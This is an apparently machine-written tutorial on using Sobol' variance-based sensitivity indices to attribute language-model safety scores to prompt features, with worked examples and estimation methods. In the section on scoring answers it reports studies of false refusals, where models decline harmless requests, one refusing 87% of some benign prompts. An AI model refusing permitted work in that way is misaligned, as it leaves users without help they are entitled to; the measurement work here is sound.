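# Sobol' Sensitivity Indices for Attributing AI Safety Measurements to Prompt Features, and the Bias from Equiprobable Bins

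## What Sobol' indices measure

Sobol' indices divide the variation in a model's output among its inputs. They are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025) and are part of sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs contributes to uncertainty in its output. Engineers and environmental scientists use them on large simulations with many uncertain parameters.

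Safety tests of language models raise a question of the same form. Suppose a team sends several thousand prompts to a model, and a grader scores every answer for harmfulness. Some prompts arrive in the middle of a long conversation, some place the request inside a story, and some are in a second language. The team wants to know which features of the prompts affected the scores, and by how much. Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), in *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, a posthumous tribute to the mathematician, describe the question behind Sobol's work in nearly these terms and consider it increasingly relevant to AI models.

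One way to measure a prompt feature's effect is to change that feature in a single prompt and record how the score changes. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, calls the mathematical version of this local sensitivity, which is the partial derivative of the output at a chosen point. The derivative describes the model only near that point, and it doesn't exist for a yes/no feature. The global approach varies all the inputs at once over their whole ranges and measures how much of the resulting spread in the output is due to each.

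### An example with known answers

A small invented example makes the definitions concrete. A grader scores answers from 0 to 10, and three features of the prompt determine the score completely:

- X1 is the number of earlier turns in the conversation. It is 0 for 70% of prompts, 1 for 20% and 4 for 10%.
- X2 and X3 are yes/no features, coded 1 and 0. Half of the prompts have each one.

The three features are independent, so knowing one of them gives no information about the others. The score is

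Y = 0.5 + g(X1) + 3·X2 + 0.5·(2·X2 − 1)(2·X3 − 1)

where g is 0 for no earlier turns, 1 for one turn and 6 for four. The last term looks odd but does something simple. The expression 2·X − 1 turns a 0 into −1 and leaves a 1 as it is, so the product is +1 when X2 and X3 agree and −1 when they differ. Agreement adds half a point and disagreement takes half a point off. The lowest possible score is exactly 0 (no earlier turns, X2 absent, X3 present) and the highest is exactly 10 (four turns, both features present).

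A real language model would not behave this neatly. It can, for instance, give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The example leaves out such complications so that readers can calculate the exact indices by hand. The average score is 2.8, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from 2.8, is 5.66.

### The first-order index

Ignoring the other two features, the average score is 2 among prompts with no earlier turns, 3 among those with one, and 8 among those with four. These are conditional means, written E[Y | X1], where X1 is the number of earlier turns. Each is the average output among prompts that share a given value of the feature. If the number of turns had no effect on the average score, all three would equal the overall average of 2.8.

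The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, turns this comparison into a share. For any feature X_i,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the conditional means, with each value of the feature weighted by how common it is. The second is the variance that remains among prompts with the same value of X_i, averaged over those values. Dividing the first term by the whole gives the first-order index:

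S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

For X1, the conditional means differ from the average of 2.8 by −0.8, 0.2 and 5.2. Squaring these differences and weighting them by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a variance of 0.448 + 0.008 + 2.704 = 3.16, so the first-order index of X1 is 3.16/5.66 = 0.558. About 86% of the 3.16 comes from the rarest value, four earlier turns, which occurs in a tenth of prompts. For X2, the conditional means are 1.3 and 4.3, each 1.5 from the average, which gives a variance of 2.25 and an index of 0.398. For X3, both conditional means are 2.8, so the index is 0.

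*Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008), a standard textbook, explains S_i using a scatterplot of the output against one input. It cuts the plot into thin vertical slices and averages the output in each slice. As the slices become very thin, the variance of those averages approaches the numerator of S_i.

*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) gives the second picture, which is about prediction. Someone guessing each score without seeing the prompt would do best to answer 2.8 every time, with a mean squared error of 5.66. If they knew the number of earlier turns, their best guess would be 2, 3 or 8, depending on the number, and the error would fall to 2.5. The drop of 3.16 is again the numerator.

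### Splitting the whole variance

The three first-order indices add up to 0.956. To see where the other 0.044 went, one has to split the score itself into pieces before splitting its variance. The idea is to write the output as a constant, plus a piece for each feature alone, plus a piece for each pair of features, and so on up to a piece for all of them together:

Y = f0 + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + … + f_12…k(X1, …, Xk)

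The pieces come from conditional means, each one with the smaller pieces already taken out:

f0 = E[Y]

f_i = E[Y | X_i] − f0

f_ij = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f0

and so on for larger groups. In the example f0 is 2.8. The piece for X1 takes the values −0.8, 0.2 and 5.2, the piece for X2 is −1.5 or +1.5, and the piece for X3 is 0 throughout. The pair X2 and X3 has a piece too, the half point for agreeing or disagreeing. Every other piece is zero.

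Built this way, each piece averages to zero over any one of its own features while the others stay put. (Hold X2 at yes and average the agreement term over X3: +0.5 half the time, −0.5 the other half.) That property is what makes the variances add up. Take any two different pieces and multiply them. At least one of the two contains a feature that the other lacks. Because the features are independent, one can average the product over that feature first, and the piece containing it averages to zero, so the whole product does. The pieces therefore have no covariance with each other, all the cross terms disappear when one takes the variance of the sum, and what remains is

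Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…k

where each V is the variance of one piece. In the example this reads 5.66 = 3.16 + 2.25 + 0.25. The missing 0.044 is 0.25/5.66, the share that belongs to X2 and X3 jointly.

Sobol' derived this variance decomposition for inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, state it for independent inputs with any distributions that give the output a finite variance, so it also covers features with two or three possible values. If the inputs are correlated, the decomposition is no longer unique. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) points out that an index can then no longer be read as a percentage of the variance.

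Dividing each variance term by Var(Y) gives shares that are never negative and sum to 1. The first-order indices are some of those shares, so they sum to at most 1, and to exactly 1 only when the output is a sum of one-feature effects, with no interactions. One of Sobol's test functions has eight inputs, two of them important. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the important two and 0.021 for each of the other six, so all eight sum to about 0.78. The remaining 22% or so of the variance comes from interactions, about half of it (0.110) from the interaction between the two important inputs.

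### The total-effect index

A complete list of shares soon becomes unmanageable. With k features there are 2^k − 1 of them: 7 for three features, 1,023 for ten. Analysts therefore usually settle for two numbers per feature, and the second of these is the total-effect index:

T_i = E[Var(Y | all features but X_i)] / Var(Y)

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes the total index T_i as the fraction of output variance that would remain if one could fix every factor except X_i. The law of total variance, this time conditioned on all the features but X_i, connects this definition to the pieces above. The variance of the conditional means contains every piece that does not involve X_i, so the remaining variance contains the pieces that do, alone or in combination. T_i therefore equals S_i plus every interaction share in which X_i takes part, and since no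 share is negative, T_i is at least as large as S_i. The gap between them measures these interactions, and a T_i visibly above S_i is the usual sign that X_i interacts with other features, according to *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025).

In the example, once the number of earlier turns and the presence or absence of X2 are known, the score can take two equally likely values, depending on X3. These values are always one point apart, so the variance is always 0.25 and T for X3 is 0.25/5.66 = 0.044. For X2, the variance depends on X3. Adding X2 raises the score by 4 points when X3 is present, for a variance of 4, and by 2 points when X3 is absent, for a variance of 1. The average variance is 2.5, so T for X2 is 2.5/5.66 = 0.442.

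| Feature | Variance alone | Variance in interactions | S_i | T_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, earlier turns | 3.16 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.558 |
| X2, yes/no | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.398 | 0.442 |
| X3, yes/no | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.044 |

The total-effect indices add up to 1.044 because the indices of X2 and X3 both include the interaction between them. The sum counts a two-way interaction twice and a three-way interaction three times, so presenting the T_i as non-overlapping shares of the variance would be misleading.

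X3 has a first-order index of exactly zero, yet it changes every prompt's score by a full point. It raises the score when X2 is present and lowers it when X2 is absent, and the two effects cancel in the average. The same can happen on a much larger scale. Saltelli and colleagues describe a model that multiplies four indicators by four uncertain weights and adds the products. The indicators vary symmetrically around zero, so a larger weight raises the result as often as it lowers it, and all four weights have a first-order index of zero. But the fourth weight has a total-effect index of 0.578, and the first-order indices of all eight inputs together account for only about a fifth of the variance. An analyst who looked only at the first-order indices would discard half of the model's inputs, including one of the most influential.

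### What to pin down and what to ignore

The two indices are used to answer different practical questions. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Importance Assessment*, Saltelli (2002) insists that an analyst choose the question before computing anything, because different measures of importance can rank the same inputs differently.

S_i helps decide which input to fix first. In the original setting, every input has a true but unknown value, and there is only enough money to measure one. Measuring the input with the largest S_i is expected to reduce the output's variance most. Similarly, a team running a safety test may be able to hold one prompt feature constant, for instance by capping conversation length, and want to choose the feature that would make the scores most uniform.

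Nobody can be sure of the answer in advance, because the effect depends on the value at which the input is fixed, and some values even increase the variance. In the example, fixing X3 at "no" lowers the variance of the score from 5.66 to 4.16, while fixing it at "yes" raises it to 7.16, because X2 then changes the score by 4 points instead of an average of 3. The variance averaged over the two values is unchanged, which is what an S_i of zero means. Saltelli therefore treats the choice as a bet on the input with the highest S_i, since fixing that input removes the most variance on average. In the example, that input is X1, the number of turns. Fixing it leaves a variance of 2.5, compared with an average of 3.41 for fixing X2.

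Because the bet is on one input at a time, it can miss interactions altogether, a risk Saltelli openly accepts. Sobol' gives the example of two chemical elements whose amounts hardly matter separately, because the effect comes from compounds that contain both. When the first-order indices sum to much less than 1, ranking inputs by S_i is not enough to show which ones matter.

T_i is for the opposite task, finding inputs that one can ignore. Saltelli and colleagues prove that an input has no influence exactly when its total-effect index is zero, whereas an input with an S_i of zero can still influence the output. If the input does nothing, then fixing all the others fixes the output, and no variance remains to average. Conversely, T_i is an average of variances, which cannot be negative, so if T_i is zero, every one of them is zero and X_i makes no difference at any combination of the other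 inputs.

In practice T_i is small but not zero, so freezing an unimportant input causes some error. Sobol' reports a theorem about this error, measured as the mean squared difference between the original and simplified outputs, divided by the variance of the original. The error is at least T_i for any frozen value, and for a value picked at random there is at least an even chance that it is below 3·T_i. Freezing X3 at either of its values gives an error of 0.088, twice its total-effect index.

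Freezing X3 is mostly harmless for predicting individual scores, but it can raise the variance of the score from 5.66 to 7.16, about a quarter, even though X3 has a T_i of only 0.044. The usual advice that one may fix an input with T_i near zero anywhere in its range without much effect on the output variance is sound, provided "near zero" is read more strictly than the phrase suggests.

### What the numbers depend on

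Both indices depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on the model. Hart and Gremaud study how much the indices change when the assumed distribution changes, which matters in fields where people often choose it on thin evidence. In the example, if the scoring formula stays the same but only 1% of prompts have four earlier turns and 79% have none, the first-order index of X1 falls from 0.558 to 0.165 and that of X2 rises from 0.398 to 0.752. Their ranking reverses even though the language model and the grader are unchanged. A statement such as "conversation length explains 56% of the harm score" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the collection of prompts.

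The indices also miss anything about the output distribution that variance does not capture. Saltelli notes that the method assumes variance is enough to describe how the output varies, and that this assumption may fail for someone interested in the tails of the distribution. People who run safety tests often care about the tails, since a few very harmful answers can matter more than the general spread of scores.

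### Where the indices come from

The ideas behind Sobol' indices are much older than the name. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) starts in 1905, when Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio for two variables with a nonlinear relationship. Later writers have used the same name for the first-order index. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits variance into main effects and interactions, and *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) traces it to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie. ANOVA was originally for tables of categorical variables, so prompt features with a handful of values are closer to its first use than to the continuous inputs of most later work. Hoeffding in 1948, Sobol' in 1969, and Efron and Stein in 1981 each extended the decomposition to continuous inputs, for different purposes. By the early 1970s, chemists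 had a variance-based method of sensitivity analysis, the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, but its original form could not compute the interaction terms.

In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990, in Russian; English version 1993), Sobol' proved the decomposition theorem and proposed a way to estimate a function's sensitivity to any group of its variables. Homma and Saltelli built on his formalism in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (1996), adding the total-effect index for single inputs.

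Looking back in 2001, Sobol' thought the definition of the indices "more or less evident" and considered the algorithm the real advance, because it needs only values of the function. The algorithm compares pairs of model runs that share some inputs and have fresh random draws of the rest. To estimate T_i, the analyst redraws only X_i and takes half the average squared change in the output. In the example, redrawing X3 changes its value half the time and moves the score by one point when it does, so the result is ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25, as before. This pick-freeze design requires running the model again at inputs the analyst chooses. A team that has only its stored prompts and scores must estimate the indices from those. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) covers only first-order indices for this purpose, because total-effect indices need far more records for stable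 estimates.

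## Choosing the prompt features and the safety output

A stored record contains a prompt and an answer, both text, but the formulas for S_i and T_i need feature values for the prompt and a numerical score for the answer. Before estimating the indices, the analyst has to choose which features to measure and how to score the answer. These choices can change an index by a factor of more than forty.

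### Turning a prompt into variables

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with varying random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). Larsen then looked for surface features of the prompts that predict whether the verdict on the answer changes from run to run. The eight features are two yes/no attributes (a question mark, a sign of computer code), four counts (words, characters, sentences, sensitive terms such as "bomb"), and two continuous measures (average word length, share of capital letters).

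That list has no unordered categories, but other studies use them. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studies false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request. It varies the persona the model must adopt (15 personas, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman), the task (three), the prompt wording (nine) and the model (16).

| Type of feature | Examples | Do values repeat? | Natural order? |
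|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no attribute | question mark, fictional framing | Always | Not needed with two values |
| Unordered category | language, template, persona | Usually | No |
| Count with a long tail | earlier turns, sensitive terms | Heavily at the low end, rarely in the tail | Yes |
| Continuous score | average word length, a classifier's rating | Seldom | Yes |

A variable's type is only a rough guide to whether its values repeat. Temperature is continuous, but Larsen used just four settings. The number of characters is discrete, but two long prompts will hardly ever have the same number.

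Repetition of feature values matters because S_i is computed from conditional means. An analyst can average the outputs directly when a value occurs in hundreds of records. But if every prompt has a different value, each average is a single output, so the variance of the averages equals the variance of the outputs and the index is 1 for any feature. The analyst then has to pool prompts with neighbouring values, which requires the values to have an order.

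How an unordered category is coded does not affect its exact index. Numbering five languages from 1 to 5 in any order leaves the same five groups of prompts and the same S_i. The numbering causes a problem only when a method treats the codes as quantities and merges languages 2 and 3 because their codes are adjacent.

Regression users often avoid such numbering with one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with several yes/no variables. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) does this for prompts assembled from parts. Each prompt has one of seven instructions, or none, and any subset of ten worked examples before the sum "3+2=", which makes 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 prompts. The instruction slot becomes seven yes/no variables, each with its own coefficient.

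Coding the seven instructions as separate yes/no variables causes a problem for Sobol' indices. A prompt can contain only one of the instructions, so the variables are not independent and their separate indices overlap. Suppose three personas are equally common and have mean scores of 2, 3 and 7. The variance of these conditional means is 4.67. If each persona is coded as its own yes/no variable, the corresponding variances are 2, 0.5 and 4.5, which add up to 7. Measuring how much persona matters overall therefore requires keeping it as a single categorical variable. The yes/no coding is fine for comparing one persona with all the rest.

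Some features also require judgement to record. Larsen's prompts came without usable topic labels, so Larsen used keyword searches to sort them into 12 harm categories, and 292 of the 876 prompts ended up under "other". Putting prompts in the wrong category mixes the groups, which usually pulls the conditional means together and makes the feature look less important than it is.

### Scoring the answer

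The simplest output is a refusal label. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This rule is easy to apply and repeatable, but it groups together refusals made for different reasons. The same study lists five, including missing context, inability to adopt the persona and objections to the content. A feature that makes one reason more common and another less common could leave the label unchanged.

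Larsen instead had a second language model, a judge, sort each answer into refusal, partial help or compliance. Calculating variance requires numbers, so partial help must be assigned a value. For the same set of answers, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once in 20 runs when the three labels were kept separate, 17.8% when partial help was counted as compliance, and 11.4% when it was counted as refusal.

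A graded score keeps more of the difference between a clean refusal and a near miss. The judge from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Computing a variance from these scores assumes that the step from 0 to 0.25 matters as much as the step from 0.75 to 1. Anyone who thinks the last step is much worse would need to change the scores before computing the indices, and this would change the results.

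*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average to the choice among three judge models. If different judges scored different parts of a dataset, the judge should be one of the features.

Some outputs require no sampling. Lauziere and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigns to "5" as its next token (a word or piece of a word), so they need only one pass per prompt. They note that this is not possible with closed models, which show only their answers. The method is also best suited to questions with a one-token answer. Whether a page of text contains usable instructions for a crime does not depend on any one token, and the probability that the page opens with "I'm sorry" is at best a proxy for this.

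The remaining choice is how many times to run each query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces a target behaviour its elicitation probability, which can be estimated by running the query many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, ran each of 313 harmful StrongREJECT queries 10,000 times and counted an answer as harmful if the judge gave it at least 0.75. They also took one greedy answer per query, for which the model always picks the most probable next token. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the queries, but 74.0% of them produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries.

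Greedy answers are therefore a poor way to remove randomness. They show whether harm is the most likely outcome of a prompt, which for most prompts it isn't, instead of how often the prompt leads to harm. They also leave some randomness in place. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of Larsen's prompts, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. The judge also adds noise, giving mixed verdicts on 9 of the 154 prompts with five identical answers.

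### What a yes/no label does to the index

Suppose a feature is present in 10% of prompts. The model gives a harmful answer to 5.5% of the prompts with the feature and 0.5% of those without it, and nothing else about the prompt affects the rate. The overall rate is 1%. By most standards this is a big effect, because the feature multiplies the risk by eleven and the prompts that have it produce 55% of all harmful answers.

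Now let Y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, with one run per prompt. The variance of a 0/1 variable with mean p is p(1 − p), so

Var(Y) = 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099

Var(E[Y | X]) = 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.055 − 0.005)² = 0.000225

S = 0.000225 / 0.0099 = 0.023

The only feature that matters gets an index of 0.023. To see why, let p now stand for the probability that a particular prompt produces a harmful answer. The law of total variance gives

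Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term, here 0.000225, is the variation between prompts. The second, 0.009675, is the model's sampling noise, or how much the output varies when the same prompt is run again. It is 43 times as large because even the risky prompts get a safe answer 94.5% of the time, so whether a particular run is harmful depends mostly on chance.

Averaging the label over R runs of each prompt divides the noise by R and leaves the first term alone:

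| Output for each prompt | S |
|---|---|
| Label from 1 run | 0.023 |
| Average of 10 runs | 0.19 |
| Average of 100 runs | 0.70 |
| Average of 1,000 runs | 0.96 |
| Underlying probability | 1 |

People who work with random simulators have long faced the same choice. *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes two approaches, one that treats the noise as an extra, unobserved input and one that analyses the expected output. The first gives 0.023 here and the second gives 1. Both are correct, but the first measures variation among individual answers, while the second measures variation in risk among prompts, which is usually what a safety team wants to know.

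The second approach requires more runs. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity for Discrete Fracture Network* (2023) uses it for simulations of fracture networks. Full runs took too much computation to repeat many times, so the study fits a fast statistical substitute for the average response and computes the indices from that. *Stochastic polynomial chaos expansions to emulate stochastic simulators* (2022) considers indices for the variance or a quantile of the response as well as the average. With a graded harm score, for example, one could analyse the 95th percentile of the scores for each prompt's answers. For a yes/no label, p determines the whole distribution, so there is nothing further to analyse.

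The noise distorts the size of the indices more than their ranking. First-order indices in one dataset share the denominator Var(Y), so noise shrinks them all by the same factor and preserves their true order. Total-effect indices behave differently, since the noise adds the same amount to each of them. Comparisons between models are riskier, because if a feature has an index of 0.02 for one model and 0.10 for another, the second model may just be less random.

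Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because for Llama 3.1 8B the majority verdict of three runs matched the majority of all 20 for 95.1% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for a single run. That is sensible advice for deciding what a model usually does, but the majority verdict is the wrong output for a Sobol' index of rare harms. In the example above, the majority verdict is "safe" for every prompt, so the variance is zero and the index is undefined. The average over runs retains how often each prompt's responses were unsafe.

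In principle, two runs per prompt are enough to correct for the noise. The noise in one run is independent of the noise in the other, so the covariance between the runs equals Var(p), and dividing by that instead of Var(Y) gives the index for the underlying probability. But this correction is unreliable for rare harms. If a team ran each of 10,000 prompts twice in the example, only about three would produce harmful responses both times, and the correction would depend entirely on those three. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, also separates the two sources of variance, using a statistical model with a separate component for the variance among responses to the same combination of model, language and topic.

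The analysis so far has ignored everything about a prompt except the feature. Prompts with identical recorded features still differ in wording, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a query can change its probability of harm by orders of magnitude. With one run per prompt, the effect of unrecorded wording can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

In the refusal data of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the task explains little of the variance in refusals, even though there is little noise. Averaged over the 16 models, the refusal rate was 1.37% for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 5.64% for rating politeness and 14.68% for rating offensiveness. If the three tasks are equally common, these rates imply a first-order index of only 0.046 for the task. The models answered at temperature 0, so most of the remaining 95% of the variance cannot be sampling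 noise. Much of it must come from differences between models, since one refused 87% of the offensiveness prompts and another refused none. A low index on a yes/no label can mean that the model is random or that other features matter more, and distinguishing the two requires repeated runs or more features.

### The mix of prompts

A yes/no feature that is present in a share q of prompts and raises the average output by d has conditional means that lie (1 − q)d above the overall average and qd below it. Weighting the squares by q and 1 − q gives its contribution to the variance:

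q(1 − q)² d² + (1 − q) q² d² = q(1 − q) d²

This is 0.25·d² at q = 50% and 0.0099·d² at q = 1%. Cutting the feature's frequency from 50% to 1% therefore divides its contribution by about 25, although its effect on each prompt is unchanged. If other inputs account for most of the variance, the feature's share falls by about the same factor. A feature found in 1% of prompts needs an effect about five times as large to rank level with one found in half of them.

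Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew personas and wordings at random for every text, so that each was about equally common. Indices from such a design describe a population in which all 15 personas are equally popular, which is not true of any real group of users. But the design makes the features close to independent and gives rare personas enough data. Indices from a log of real conversations would describe actual use, but they would shrink towards zero for anything rare.

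The mix of requests in a benchmark can be arbitrary, and it affects how features rank. Of Larsen's 876 requests, 112 concern copyrighted material, the category with the highest compliance rate (45.9%). If only 1% of the requests concerned copyright, the factor q(1 − q) for that feature would be eleven times smaller, and copyright might drop out of the ranking.

Hart and Gremaud propose a test of how far a set of indices depends on the assumed distribution, and it requires no new model runs. It has four steps:

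1. Compute the indices in the usual way, with a pick-freeze design.
2. Divide the range of each input into intervals, and calculate how quickly a chosen index would change if each interval became slightly more or less probable.
3. Combine these small changes into the one that moves the index most, with larger changes for the inputs that matter more.
4. Recompute all the indices by giving the existing runs new weights, and report the highest and lowest values.

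Reweighting makes the estimates less precise, because a few runs may carry most of the weight. Hart and Gremaud therefore accept a new distribution only if the standard deviation of the estimates stays below a limit, and they suggest 1.5 times its original value. In their main example, a simulation of a spreading contaminant with nine uncertain inputs, the strength of the source has the largest total-effect index, but it falls to fifth place under the least favourable reweighting. Three other inputs have hardly any influence under any of the distributions tried, so the finding that they matter little is much more robust than the finding that source strength matters most.

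The method assumes independent inputs with continuous distributions, which rules out most prompt features. The companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), reweights all the inputs jointly, which allows for correlation, but it still requires continuous distributions.

The idea also works easily for features with a few values. If 10% of the stored prompts have a feature and the team wants the indices for a mix with 2%, it can give each record with the feature a weight of 0.2 and each record without it a weight of 0.98/0.9, then recalculate. This assumes that prompts with the feature would be the same sort of prompts in the new mix. Reweighting also adds no information, so if only 20 records have the feature, the indices for a mix in which half of all prompts have it still depend on those 20 records for that half. Because the recalculation takes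 little compute, a ranking of prompt features reported without it for at least one other plausible mix deserves some suspicion.

### When the harms that matter are rare

Saltelli's objection that variance can miss the tails of the output distribution still applies. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) addresses the same problem in engineering, where the concern is rare failures.

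Their field's reply is to change the output and keep the method. Reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis replaces the score with an indicator that is 1 when the score reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The first-order index becomes

S_i = Var(P(Y ≥ t | X_i)) / (P(1 − P)), where P = P(Y ≥ t)

Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this target sensitivity analysis, because it concerns whether the critical event occurs. Conditional sensitivity analysis uses only cases inside the critical region, and its results can differ widely from those of target sensitivity analysis. Applied to harm, target analysis would show which features lead to severe answers, and conditional analysis would show which features make severe answers worse.

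The three-feature example from the previous section shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A score of 9 or more requires four earlier turns and X2 to be present, and a score of 10 also requires X3.

| Output | How often | S, X1 (turns) | S, X2 | S, X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 | – | 0.558 | 0.398 | 0 | 0.956 |
| Score of 9 or more | 5% | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.526 |
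| Score of 10 | 2.5% | 0.231 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.282 |

X2 is almost as important as the number of turns for the score, but its first-order index nearly vanishes for severe answers. The first-order index of X3 is zero for the score but matches that of X2 at the highest threshold. The sums of the first-order indices fall because extreme scores require several features at once, so interactions account for most of the variance. The total-effect index of X3 rises from 0.044 for the score to 0.513 for a score of 10. First-order indices alone are therefore not enough for a threshold output.

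The indicator answers the objection about variance. The mean of a 0/1 output determines its whole distribution, so there is no tail that the variance fails to capture. But the indices are hard to estimate when the event is rare, and Raguet and Marrel warn that most of the data are then zeroes. The method in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) needs 600,000 runs for one set of indices on a test problem with four inputs. Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, find that ordinary random sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, though their indices are Shapley effects, which divide the variance differently.

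Raguet and Marrel suggest a softer indicator that gives partial credit to near misses. A case at distance D from the critical region gets the value exp(−D/s), where the analyst chooses s. With a threshold of 9 and s = 2, a score of 8 counts as 0.61 and a score of 4 as 0.08. More records then contribute, on the assumption that near misses have the same causes as the event itself. That assumption may not hold for language models, because a partial refusal may score close to a dangerous answer but have quite different causes.

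It is also possible to work mainly from the harmful cases. *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023) estimates the indices from a set of failures alone. For a feature with a few values, Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this. Let q_v be the share of prompts with value v, f_v the share of harmful answers that come from those prompts, and P the overall rate of harm. Then

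S_i = P/(1 − P) × Σ (f_v − q_v)² / q_v

In the yes/no example, the feature is present in 10% of all prompts and in 55% of those that get harmful answers, so the sum is 0.45²/0.1 + 0.45²/0.9 = 2.25. Multiplying by 0.01/0.99 gives 0.023 again. If harm were ten times rarer but the proportions stayed the same, the sum would still be 2.25 and the index would fall to 0.002. The multiplier is the same for every feature, so the sums alone determine the ranking. The sums are also much easier to compare across models with different rates of harm.

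If the records contain no harmful answers, the indicator never varies and the index is undefined, whichever formula is used. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers has about a 60% chance of being absent from 5,000 records. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of that size with 500 samples per query by steering the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighting the answers to recover the original model's rate. This requires new runs and access to the model's internals, so a team with only stored records can't use it.

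## Estimating first-order indices by grouping existing data into bins

A pick-freeze design has better-understood errors than an estimate from existing records, but it requires far more model evaluations and is awkward to carry out with prompts.

### New runs or existing records

To estimate the first-order index of X1 with a pick-freeze design, the analyst draws the features of a prompt at random, redraws all of them except X1, and runs the model on both prompts. Once X1 is known, the two scores Y and Y′ are independent and both have the mean E[Y | X1], so their product averages E[Y | X1]². Averaging that over X1 and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves

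Cov(Y, Y′) = Var(E[Y | X1])

which is the numerator of the index. In the three-feature example with conditional means of 2, 3 and 8, the product averages 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 64 = 11. Subtracting 2.8² = 7.84 gives 3.16, the same as before.

The usual version starts with two independent sets of N inputs. For each feature, it adds a mixed set, which copies the first set but takes that feature's values from the second. The mixed set shares only that feature with the second set, so comparing their outputs gives S_i. It differs from the first set only in that feature, so comparing their outputs gives T_i. With d features, the total is N(d + 2) runs, or 12,000 for N = 1,000 and ten features. If the team also wants ten answers per prompt to reduce the model's sampling noise, it needs 120,000. Estimating only the first-order indices still takes N(d + 1) runs, according to Costa, Gadat and colleagues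 (2025) in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*. Their algorithm updates every index after each new pair and stores no data, but it still needs pairs of chosen inputs.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, point out that the formula can also be unreliable for small indices, because it then subtracts two large, nearly equal numbers, and a small error in either can be larger than their difference. They recommend Art Owen's "Correlation 2" estimator, which multiplies differences between outputs and works well for indices below about 0.1. It uses four sets of inputs, while the standard estimator uses two.

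With prompts, writing the inputs is the greater obstacle. Redrawing nine features while holding the tenth fixed requires writing a new prompt with exactly that combination of features, and some combinations hardly exist, such as a one-sentence prompt of 3,000 words. A team may also have records from a model version that nobody can run any more.

Given-data estimation can use the same N records for every index because each record has a value for every feature. The analyst can sort the records by prompt length for one index and by average word length for the next, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of features. In *Global sensitivity measures from given data*, Plischke, Borgonovo and Smith (2013) applied the idea to a NASA model of the risks of lunar missions, which has 872 uncertain inputs. They estimated that a pick-freeze design would take about 57 million runs. They instead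 used 65,536 existing runs, which took about ten minutes to process on a personal computer.

Existing records can be the better choice even for a team that can make new runs. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2022), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, compare the two approaches for six inputs and 700 runs. Pick-freeze must split the runs into seven sets, so N is only 100, while a given-data estimator uses all 700 runs for every index.

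### From records to an index

The given-data method goes back to Pearson's correlation ratio. *Computing Global Sensitivity Measures from Given Samples* describes sorting the records into classes by the input, averaging the output in each class, and comparing the variance between classes with the total variance. Plischke and colleagues adopted the method as a by-product of their work on a different sensitivity measure, which is based on the whole distribution of the output and uses the same classes.

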